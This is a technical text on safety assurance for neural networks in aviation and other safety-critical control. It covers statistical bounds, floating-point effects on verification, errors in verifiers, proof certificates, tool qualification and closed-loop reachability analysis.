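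This 99% is an average over both the choice of the 999 bearings and the choice of the new one, so coverage may be lower for the particular 999 that the engineers used. In about one such set in 20, the true coverage is below 98.4%. Coverage may also be lower for a particular kind of input. If 5% of the bearings run in a hot engine bay, the margin could be too small for 20% of those and large enough for all the others, and overall coverage would still be 99%. Engineers can calibrate each known condition separately if they have enough examples of each.

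The method still needs large samples. With n examples and a finite margin, α must be at least 1/(n + 1), so a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ requires about a billion examples.

The verification tool NNV3 applies the idea to output sets. It runs the network on inputs sampled from the stated set and calculates a region that covers the outputs with a chosen probability. Tumlin and colleagues report its use on large networks that outline regions in lung X-rays, for which exact analysis is infeasible. The running time depends mainly on how long one run of the network takes. The region may miss the outputs of some inputs in the set, so a counterexample may exist even when the region satisfies the property.

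### Generalisation bounds

Generalisation bounds limit how much worse a network can perform on new data than on its training data. The simplest one covers any network that training could have produced. If there are M possible networks and n independent training examples, then with confidence 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so M is 2^416,000 and ln M is about 288,000. With a million training examples, the gap is at most 38 percentage points. For an image classifier with 3.6 million parameters, the same formula gives a bound of more than 600 points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

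PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are often tighter because they measure how much the network learned instead of how many networks are possible. Engineers choose a probability distribution P over the weights before they see the data, and a distribution Q afterwards. With confidence 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

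KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If both are normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². A larger s therefore tightens the bound, but the network must then work with less precise weights. With a KL value of 5,000, 60,000 examples and 99% confidence, the gap is at most 20 percentage points. Strictly, the bound applies to networks with weights drawn at random from Q. As with smoothing, engineers need a further argument to extend the guarantee to the fixed network they install.

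*Machine Learning Application Approval* describes the MLEAP project, in which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis calculated several generalisation bounds for EASA, whose guidance includes objectives on generalisation. They started with small networks and data sets, then moved to aviation uses. The bounds could limit the generalisation gap precisely for moderately sized networks, but were inconclusive for deep ones. How each bound behaved also depended on the architecture, and some measures based on the size of the weights got worse as actual generalisation improved. A developer therefore cannot assume that a network with a smaller value of such a measure generalises better.

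An independent test set usually gives a tighter result. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. For one frozen network, it gives a gap of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 1.5 points with 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, regardless of the network's size. Generalisation bounds are most useful when developers cannot spare enough data for testing. The MLEAP partners recommend supplementing them with statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and error analysis.

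### The proposal in "Bounding the Black Box"

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for high-risk AI systems in general. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of disturbances ε. The developer then has to show that the system's failure probability is no higher than δ under disturbances in that range, using two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the network's internals.

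RoMA adds random disturbances to an input and records the highest score among the wrong classes for each one. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a score exceeds the failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one class, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

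Fixing the limit before measuring is an advantage because a developer cannot then adjust it to fit the result. Levy and Perl also divide the total risk among conditions such as glare, lens damage and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. This shows which condition accounts for most of the permitted risk.

The method cannot support the figures they suggest. Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, for which they describe the procedure but report no measurements. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets developers calculate the sample size in advance, without giving the result. For an error margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence it is

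n = ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

or about 73,000 years at a million images per second. The bound for trials without a failure needs 500 million times fewer, since Hoeffding's inequality takes no account of how little a rare event varies. The limit is also per hour, while the measured probability is per image. At ten images per second, 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

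The fitted curve adds an error that Hoeffding's inequality does not bound. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 makes the network fail. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples will include no failures. The sampled scores may then look normal, and the curve could give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, which is 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling may miss a narrow failure region and lead someone to certify an unsafe system.

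The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from tests with failure rates much higher than the proposed limit. On ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took under 16 minutes and its estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%. In a test with typing errors in text, it estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%, and at 93.94% when the true value was 93.84%. These are good results, but even an error of 0.001 percentage points would be 10,000 times the proposed limit.

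A more basic problem is that gRoMA starts only from images the network classifies correctly. If a braking system overlooks 5% of pedestrians in undisturbed images, the calculation leaves out those images, and the system could still receive its certificate. Developers would have to measure this ordinary error rate separately and add it in. The proposal is a reasonable outline for a certification procedure, and RoMA is a quick way to compare networks, but a certificate for 10⁻⁹ would have no statistical basis.

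### Do the trials resemble operation?

All these figures, except the randomised-smoothing certificates and the exact counts, assume that the test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls this match between distributions essential for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody knows how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a reliability for another.

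A change in how often a condition occurs can matter as much as a fault in the network. Suppose a network fails on 1% of foggy images and on one in a million others. If 0.1% of the test images are foggy, its failure probability in the test is about 0.000011. At an airport where 5% of the images are foggy, the same network's failure probability is about 0.0005, or about 46 times higher. If engineers can justify the claim that no kind of input is more than c times as frequent in service as in the test, then the failure probability in service is at most c times the tested one.

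No such factor exists for conditions that the test left out completely. If one input in 10,000 comes from such conditions, the engineers have to assume that the network fails on every such input, so their bound on the failure probability cannot fall below 0.0001 however many other images they test.

Video makes a test look much larger than it is. A camera taking 30 images per second records 460,000 of them in 4.3 hours. If the scene changes only every ten seconds, those images contain about 1,500 independent trials. The 99% bound is then about 0.003, not 0.00001. When images within a scene are only partly alike, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

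n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of images per scene and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With m = 300 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 460,000 images count as about 15,000. Scenes recorded on the same day at the same airport may be related too. It is often better to count a whole landing approach or encounter as one trial. This also fits the safety analysis, since 300 wrong images in a row may cause a single dangerous event.

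Wrong labels also limit how low a failure probability a test can support. If the people who labelled the images overlooked one pedestrian in 10,000, a network that overlooks the same pedestrians passes every trial. No number of trials can then support a failure probability of 0.00001.

Reusing the test data weakens the confidence level. A network with a failure probability of 0.00001 has a 1% chance of passing 460,000 trials. If developers test 20 such networks, intending to keep one that passes, they have up to about a 20% chance of finding one. They can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which raises the number of trials to about 760,000, provided they chose all 20 networks before seeing any results. Cima and colleagues also allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control. The correction no longer applies once developers retrain a network to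 avoid the failures they saw.

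## Checking the deployed program and the verifier

Most verifiers analyze an ideal network that calculates with unlimited precision. The installed network is a program whose numbers have 32, 16 or 8 bits, so its outputs differ slightly from the ideal ones. The verifier is also a program, usually a large one, and may contain errors. Before engineers use a proof as safety evidence, they have to show that it is correct and that it also holds for the installed program.

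### Why the installed network gives different results

SoftSign is an activation function that takes little computation:

SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as x increases. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give two inputs for which it does decrease in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic:

- x = 15 gives 15/16 = 0.9375.
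- x = 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994.

The exact result for the second input is about 0.00000001 above 0.9375. But the 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the program rounds the denominator from 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381, and the quotient falls below 0.9375. The program is therefore not monotone, even though a proof that SoftSign is monotone is mathematically correct.

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If it starts with 100, it rounds each small number away and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 101. A layer with hundreds of inputs can add them in a very large number of orders. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), the order depends on the processor, the software library and even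 the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, it may change from one run to the next.

To remove such differences, engineers have to describe the network in more detail than a formula does. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* distinguishes four levels of description, each of which adds to the one before:

- the mathematical formula
- the number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it
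- the order of all additions and multiplications, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh
- the assignment of each operation to the hardware

At the last level, two compilers, or two settings of the same compiler, can produce programs with different outputs from the same source code. A compiler may keep an intermediate result in a register with extra precision, or move it to memory, which rounds it. It may also merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice.

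In 2021, two research groups showed that such effects can defeat robustness proofs. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network, while Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors inside the verifier. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or the order of the calculation. One such network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration proved robustness for some images that a network of this kind misclassified at a different precision.

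Szász and colleagues designed their network to deceive, so an ordinary network is unlikely to be this sensitive. The result matters most to a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust. For other networks, the main danger is a property that holds with almost no margin. Rounding can also remove a violation. When Manino and colleagues translated 208 competition tasks with known counterexamples into C code, the counterexamples for two of the tasks no longer violated the property.

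### Verifying the C code itself

One could avoid this problem by verifying the program instead of the ideal network. General-purpose software verifiers already search C programs for errors and account for floating-point rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs that contain activation functions, single layers or whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property already known to be true or false, and 450 are true. For functions with a single input, the researchers checked the property by trying every possible 32-bit value.

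Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program:

| Tool | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. CBMC solved the most, but 121 of the 426 violations it reported do not exist. A false alarm mainly wastes time, since engineers can check it by running the program on the reported input. PeSCo's ten false proofs are more serious because nothing draws attention to them.

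Many of the false alarms came from programs that call the standard mathematical library, whose code the tools did not have. Supplying that code removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on these programs, but it made CPAChecker and PeSCo worse, and most of their answers were then wrong.

Network size is the other obstacle. On average, the tools solved 42% of the tasks on single layers, but less than 10% in every group of whole networks. Progress has been uneven. The 2024 version of ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave 162 correct answers. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and none wrong. For now, software verifiers are useful for checking activation functions and very small layers. Even there, exhaustive testing may be simpler. A function with one 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion inputs,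 which take about 72 minutes to test at a million per second.

### Extending the proof to the program

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up (outward rounding). With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 becomes the range from 100 to 101, which contains the exact sum. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds also contain the deployed program's output if the verifier uses the same number format and order of additions as the program. The guarantee no longer holds if the order differs. For example, a verifier that adds 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 before adding 100 makes no rounding error, so its range contains only 101, but a computer that starts with 100 gets 100.

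Error analysis can cover every order at once. For a sum of n products, the difference between the computed and the exact result is at most about

n · u · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. With 50 products of at most 1 each, the error is at most 0.00015. Engineers then calculate how much the later layers can magnify this error and add the errors that those layers make themselves. If the total is at most δ and the verifier proves y ≤ 2.5 − δ for the ideal network, the installed network satisfies y ≤ 2.5. The formula gives a very large δ when some weights are enormous compared with others. In that case the proof fails, which is a useful warning about a network from an outside supplier.

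*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* applies the same idea to test results. Its example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The network's average error on the test data was 0.053 on the network's own scale, and the limit was 0.07, so the installed version could deviate by up to 0.017 without exceeding the limit. The strictest of eight such criteria left room for a deviation of only 0.008. The researchers then measured how far each version deviated from the original:

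| Number format | Largest deviation | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point (C code on an avionics processor) | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (standard) | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | no |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no |

The error depends on how a format divides its bits as well as how many it has. BF16 is the same length as the standard 16-bit format, but it uses more bits for range and fewer for precision. The deviations were measured on 4,288 test samples, so another input could produce a larger one. They are enough to preserve an average measured on those samples, but a formal proof needs a δ that holds for every input in the property's input set.

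Engineers who install a network with integer weights can also verify that version directly. Integer additions are exact if no result overflows, so their order does not matter. The verifier still has to widen its bounds wherever the program scales a sum and rounds it to a whole number, which adds an error of up to half a step. It also has to rule out overflow. The product of two 8-bit numbers can reach 16,384, so a 16-bit sum may overflow after two products, whereas a 32-bit sum can hold about 131,000 products. The NNV3 experiment with uncertain weights covered weight rounding but not integer arithmetic.

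### Code with a fixed meaning

All these methods are easier to apply if engineers know exactly which operations the program performs, and in what order. ACETONE, a code generator from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and its partners, turns the description of a trained network into plain C code that performs the described operations one after another. The code's outputs match those of the training framework except for small numerical errors. In a test on an avionics processor, the outputs of ACETONE's code for a network that estimates loads on a helicopter differed from the original network's by at most 0.0000007. Engineers can also calculate the code's worst-case execution time, which they need to show that the output always arrives on time.

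*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several processor cores. A schedule fixed before compilation assigns each layer to a core, and the layer's C code stays the same. The program can therefore run faster without changing the order of additions within a layer. The method suits small and medium-sized networks, because the processor's memory still limits network size.

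A code generator has to read the network from a file, usually in the ONNX format. Roy and colleagues note that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically precise definition of what each operation does. It records the type of each number but not, for example, what should happen when a result exceeds the type's range. ONNX also changes often. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 149 additions and 217 updates to ONNX operations over 18 versions. If engineers do not record the version, the same file may later describe a slightly different calculation.

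The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group, whose members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA, is preparing a restricted version of ONNX for safety-critical use. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* reports that the group defines each operation at two levels, one purely mathematical and one close to program code. The researchers then prove that the second level agrees with the first and extract C code from the second. The accompanying collection of files, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, contains proofs for operations such as addition and the sigmoid function. Manufacturers could use the extracted code as a reference for testing faster implementations. The work covers only some of ONNX's operations so far, and engineers may have to rewrite their network to fit such a subset. In the helicopter study, engineers always had to adapt the exported file before a code generator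 would accept it. For the weight estimator, they had to design the program's model by hand because no available generator supported the estimator's recurrent layers.

The compiler is the last program that can change the calculation. CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. Using it rules out differences caused by compiler errors, but the source code must still fix the order of the operations.

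### Errors in verifiers

A sound method can still give false proofs if its program contains a bug. Such bugs are hard to notice, because engineers use a verifier when they don't know whether the property is true. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to expose these bugs. It contains 26 small networks with 206 known counterexamples. Each counterexample disproves a property, so a verifier that reports the property as proved must contain an error. The researchers trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only counterexamples that neither a search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor a second collection of attacks could find. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly, which helps explain why attacks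 miss them.

The benchmark exposed errors in three of the four verifiers tested. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, which slides a window across the image and outputs the average of the values inside it. On one network, both tools reported proofs of all nine false properties when they split on neurons. Both used the same library to compute bounds, and the library's code was correct only if the window moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the library calculated wrong bounds without giving a warning. Its developers have corrected the error.

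The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, wrongly reported proofs of all ten false properties of a network with tanh and 19 of 20 on small transformers. Its developers suspect the connection to an external optimisation program, but nobody has found the exact cause. PyRAT gave no false proofs, but it could not read the transformers. A lack of errors on this benchmark is limited evidence that a verifier is correct, because the networks have at most 75 inputs and cover only nine designs.

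Given these findings, if α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had both confirmed a property of an average-pooling network, the second result would have added almost no evidence. Engineers who want independent confirmation need tools that share neither a bounds library nor an external solver.

The yearly competition cannot reveal every error either, because the organisers usually do not know in advance whether a property is true. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, which is unlikely on hard tasks where every attack fails. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs of every property on a set of image transformers. No other participant found a counterexample, and the results were found to be unsound only later. ACT's unconfirmed proofs in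 the 2026 competition may be a similar case.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of a reference program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not use the result to declare another tool's proof wrong.

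Suppose the property is y < 2.5. An input with a reference output of 2.5001 refutes it, one with 2.49995 is accepted as a counterexample only because of the tolerance, and one with 2.499 is rejected. The rule is fair to the competitors, but the reference program also rounds its results, so its output doesn't establish what the installed program will do. For safety evidence, engineers should run the input on the target computer and ask for more margin even if the output only comes close to violating the property.

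### Certificates that a small program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that proving a modern verifier contains no errors would be close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can record its proof in a certificate, which a separate, much simpler program checks. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the proof.

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows what a certificate contains. The property was y ≤ 2.5, and in the case z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the output is y = x₁ + x₂. A counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

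- −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2.5
- x₁ ≤ 1
- x₂ ≤ 1

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so this case contains no counterexample. The certificate for the case is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1). In general, the conditions have the form Ax ≤ b, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists what the checker has to confirm about the multipliers λ:

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

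Farkas's lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the conditions contradict one another. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input set, by checking that every split on a neuron has one branch for z ≥ 0 and one for z ≤ 0.

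The checker itself must be reliable. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so rounding could affect its result too. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids rounding errors by writing the multipliers as fractions and checking them exactly. Other researchers have written a checker for Marabou's certificates in a language that also let them prove the checker correct.

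Certificates can become extremely large because the verifier may record millions of cases and many intermediate facts. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived during the search but did not need for the proof. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. The extra verification time is worthwhile if an assessor has to store the proof and check it again.

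A certificate confirms only the statement given to the verifier. If the program that reads the ONNX file misinterprets a layer, the certificate may be a valid proof about the wrong network. Certificates also normally assume exact arithmetic, so engineers still need the margin δ. Few verifiers produce certificates, and methods that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce them.

### Qualifying a tool in aviation

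Aviation engineers have to qualify a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for a particular use, if they rely on its output without checking it separately. The standard DO-330 defines five levels of rigour, and the required level depends on the assurance level of the airborne software and the harm a fault in the tool could cause. A code generator can introduce an error into the airborne software, so it needs the highest tool level when that software is level A. A verifier can only miss an existing error, so it needs one of the two lowest tool levels.

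In return, the applicant receives certification credit, which allows it to eliminate, reduce or automate some of the standard's objectives, according to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*. The CompCert project announced this qualification, for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 airliners, in March 2026. It was the first time anyone could claim credit for critical avionics software from using a compiler. The project calls the qualification a huge effort, even though the compiler already came with a mathematical proof.

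AbsInt, the company that carried out the qualification, sells support kits for its other analysis tools. Each kit specifies the tool's requirements and a test plan, and includes test cases with scripts to run them. A kit for a neural-network verifier would need at least a list of the supported layers with all their settings, the permitted number formats, and tests with known counterexamples. The settings matter because a test with only the usual window movement would have missed the error in average pooling.

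Leading verifiers change every year, and each new version would have to be at least partly requalified. Qualifying a certificate checker is likely to be more practical, because the checker is small and rarely has to change. Since it checks every result, engineers could argue that the verifier needs no qualification. The program that translates the network and the property for the checker would still need scrutiny.

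### From the training framework to the target hardware

A proof can lose its validity at each step between training and installation. Engineers can guard against this by working through the steps in order:

1. Freeze the weights and export the network. Record the versions of the training framework, the exporter and the file format.
2. Compare the exported network with the original on the test data and at the limits of the operating ranges. Explain every difference that is too large to be a rounding error.
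3. Choose the number format, code generator, compiler, compiler settings and processor. Make sure that the program always performs its operations in the same order.
4. Calculate a limit δ on the difference between the exact and the installed network for every input in the property's input set, and rule out overflow.
5. Tighten each property by δ, then verify the same exported file that the code generator will read.
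6. Test the verifier on networks with known counterexamples that use the same types of layers and the same settings.
7. Check the certificates with a separate program. If the verifier produces none, repeat the proofs with a tool that shares no library for bounds and no solver with the first.
8. Generate and compile the program, then run it on the target hardware with the test data. A single deviation larger than δ means that the error analysis is wrong.
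9. Run the inputs that came closest to violating a property on the target hardware as well.
10. After any change, return to the earliest step it affects. A new compiler version leads back to step 3, and retraining leads back to step 1.

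## From the component to the whole system

A network in a control loop affects its own later inputs. If it misjudges an aircraft's position, the controller steers the wrong way, and the next camera image is taken from a position where the network may perform even worse. Neither a failure rate per input nor a proof about a single output accounts for this feedback, so engineers need a separate analysis to estimate the risk of an accident from these component-level results.

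### Errors that settle and errors that grow

Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane. At each step a network estimates this distance with an error of e metres, and the controller corrects half of the estimate:

new x = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

If the estimate is always 1 metre too high, the vehicle settles 1 metre to the left of the centre. If the network swaps left and right, its estimate is −x instead of x, and each step multiplies the distance from the centre by 1.5. A vehicle that starts 0.5 metres from the centre is 5.7 metres away after six steps. Both faults produce an error of exactly 1 metre at the start, so a test that scores single images would give them the same score.

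The danger of an error also depends on where the aircraft is. An estimate that is 1 metre off is harmless in the middle of a wide taxiway and dangerous at its edge, but averaging the error over test images combines both cases.

### Following every state around the loop

Closed-loop reachability encloses every state the system can enter. Engineers call the controlled machine the plant and describe its motion by equations. The calculation repeats four steps:

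1. Take a set that contains every state the system may be in.
2. Bound the network's outputs over this set, for example with zonotopes.
3. Use the plant's equations to enclose all the states it can reach before the network's next output.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, and start again from the new set.

Every enclosure contains some states that the real system cannot enter, and the calculation for the next step includes them. In the example above, if the network is perfect and x lies between −1 and 1, the correction 0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that does not track how the correction depends on x subtracts the correction's interval from the interval for x and gets a range from −1.5 to 1.5, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the calculated range is ±58 and the true range is ±0.001.

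If the tool keeps the dependence and encloses the correction as 0.5x ± 0.1, the half-width r of the set becomes 0.5r + 0.1 at each step and settles at 0.2. It settles because the loop halves every deviation. If a slower loop removes only 10% of each deviation per step and the enclosure adds a fifth of the half-width, the set grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step and is about 117 times as wide after 50 steps. Splitting the starting set often helps, because the added error shrinks faster than the set does.

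Tools also lose precision when they simplify the sets. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a method that finds how far the next state can extend in chosen directions and continues with the resulting polyhedron. The polyhedron's corners may contain states that no run of the system reaches.

The plant also moves continuously between two network outputs, which makes verification harder. Some tools enclose this motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an interval added for the error. *Closing the Loop* (2026) instead replaces the motion with separate steps of length Δt, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt, and applies branch and bound to the whole loop. For the equation dx/dt = −x and Δt = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9, whereas the exact factor is about 0.905. A proof for the stepwise system therefore holds for the continuous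 one only if engineers also account for this difference.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

Researchers compare such tools every year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition that does not rank them. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

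CORA's developers reported results for 23 tasks, with 14 proofs, seven violations and two tasks undecided. These are some of them:

| Task | States | Period covered | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | proved | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 5 s | proved | 33.4 s |
| Aeroplane keeping its attitude | 12 | 2 s | violated | 6.8 s |
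| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | undecided | 95.0 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 411.6 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | proved | 2.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | proved for a smaller starting set | 227.2 s |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA proved the property for the 12-state quadrotor, where six states start at exactly zero, but failed on the four-state spacecraft. The spacecraft's simulated runs looked stable, yet the computed enclosure of its reachable states "explodes over time". The spacecraft's property also has almost no margin, because the speed at the nearest and fastest starting point is 0.396 m/s and the limit there is 0.403 m/s.

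Training the robot's second controller on sets of states instead of single states cut the proof time by a factor of 180. For the pole, CORA reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, so the proof covers only 2.6% of the original starting volume.

The results also depend on how the tools model the system. In VerticalCAS, a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. CORA's developers tried four initial vertical speeds. If the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, two of these speeds led to a near collision. If the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, three did, including one that was missed under the first assumption.

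The tool immrax lets the controller react continuously, while the benchmarks hold its output fixed between control times. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) attributes the previous year's conflicting results on two benchmarks to this difference. Each result may be correct for the system its tool analysed.

### Barrier functions

A reachable set covers a limited period. A barrier function can prove safety for an unlimited one without following the system's motion. It assigns a number B(x) to every state x, and Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, list three conditions:

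- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- dB/dt < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

For the system to become unsafe, B would have to rise from zero or below to a positive value. This cannot happen, because B is falling whenever it equals zero.

Suppose a vehicle moves according to dx/dt = −x + e, where e is the network's error and never exceeds 0.4 in size. The vehicle starts within 0.5 metres of the centre, and a distance of 2 metres or more is unsafe. The function B(x) = x² − 1 is at most −0.75 at the start and at least 3 in the unsafe region. At x = 1 and x = −1, where B is zero,

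dB/dt = 2x(−x + e) = −2 + 2xe ≤ −2 + 0.8 = −1.2.

The vehicle therefore stays safe forever. The argument works for any error smaller than 1 metre, so engineers can also specify that limit as a property of the component.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at its target. V must be zero at the target, and everywhere else V must be positive and dV/dt must be negative. If these conditions hold only in part of the state space, the proof covers starting points in a closed region V(x) ≤ c that lies within that part.

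For the same vehicle, V(x) = x² gives dV/dt = −2x² + 2xe. With a perfect network, the derivative is negative everywhere except at x = 0, but with an error of up to 0.4, it is certain to be negative only when the vehicle is more than 0.4 metres from the centre. Engineers can then prove that the vehicle approaches this 0.4-metre zone, but not that it settles exactly at the centre.

### Training and proving these functions

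For complicated plants, nobody can guess B or V, so researchers train another network to represent it. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) describe the usual loop in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. A learner trains the function on sampled states, often together with the controller. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space, and any counterexample goes into the next round of training.

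Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the two steps for barrier functions. At each training step they enclose the values of B and dB/dt with zonotopes and minimise

max(0, ε − lowest B over the unsafe set) + max(0, highest B over the starting set) + Σ max(0, ε + highest dB/dt over piece i).

The pieces in the sum together contain every state where B is zero, and ε is a small positive number. When the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold and the proof is complete. The set of states where B is zero changes whenever the weights change, so the algorithm has to find the pieces again each time. It does this by splitting the state space and discarding the parts where the bounds on B exclude zero.

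Both approaches become much harder as the number of state dimensions grows. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a check on a regular grid. With 100 points per dimension, the check needs a million points in three dimensions and 10¹² in six. The six-dimensional stability proofs for a drone in the 2026 verifier competition show that branch and bound does much better than a fixed grid.

Beyond that, the guarantees usually become weaker or harder to check. *ConDR* (2026) tests learned reachability functions on systems with three to 13 dimensions. It compares the three-dimensional result with an exact method on a grid of 81 points per dimension. The same resolution in 13 dimensions would need about 6 × 10²⁴ points, so there is no exact solution for comparison. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) reaches 28 dimensions with a simulated swimming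 robot, but its sets come from conformal prediction and contain the robot's path only with a chosen probability.

### Collisions that the ACAS Xu networks cause

The ACAS Xu networks show that proofs about single outputs can fall far short of proving a whole system safe. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the 45 networks reduced a table of over 2 GB to about 3 MB, but nobody had proved that they prevent collisions from every starting position. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had proved this only for two simplified systems.

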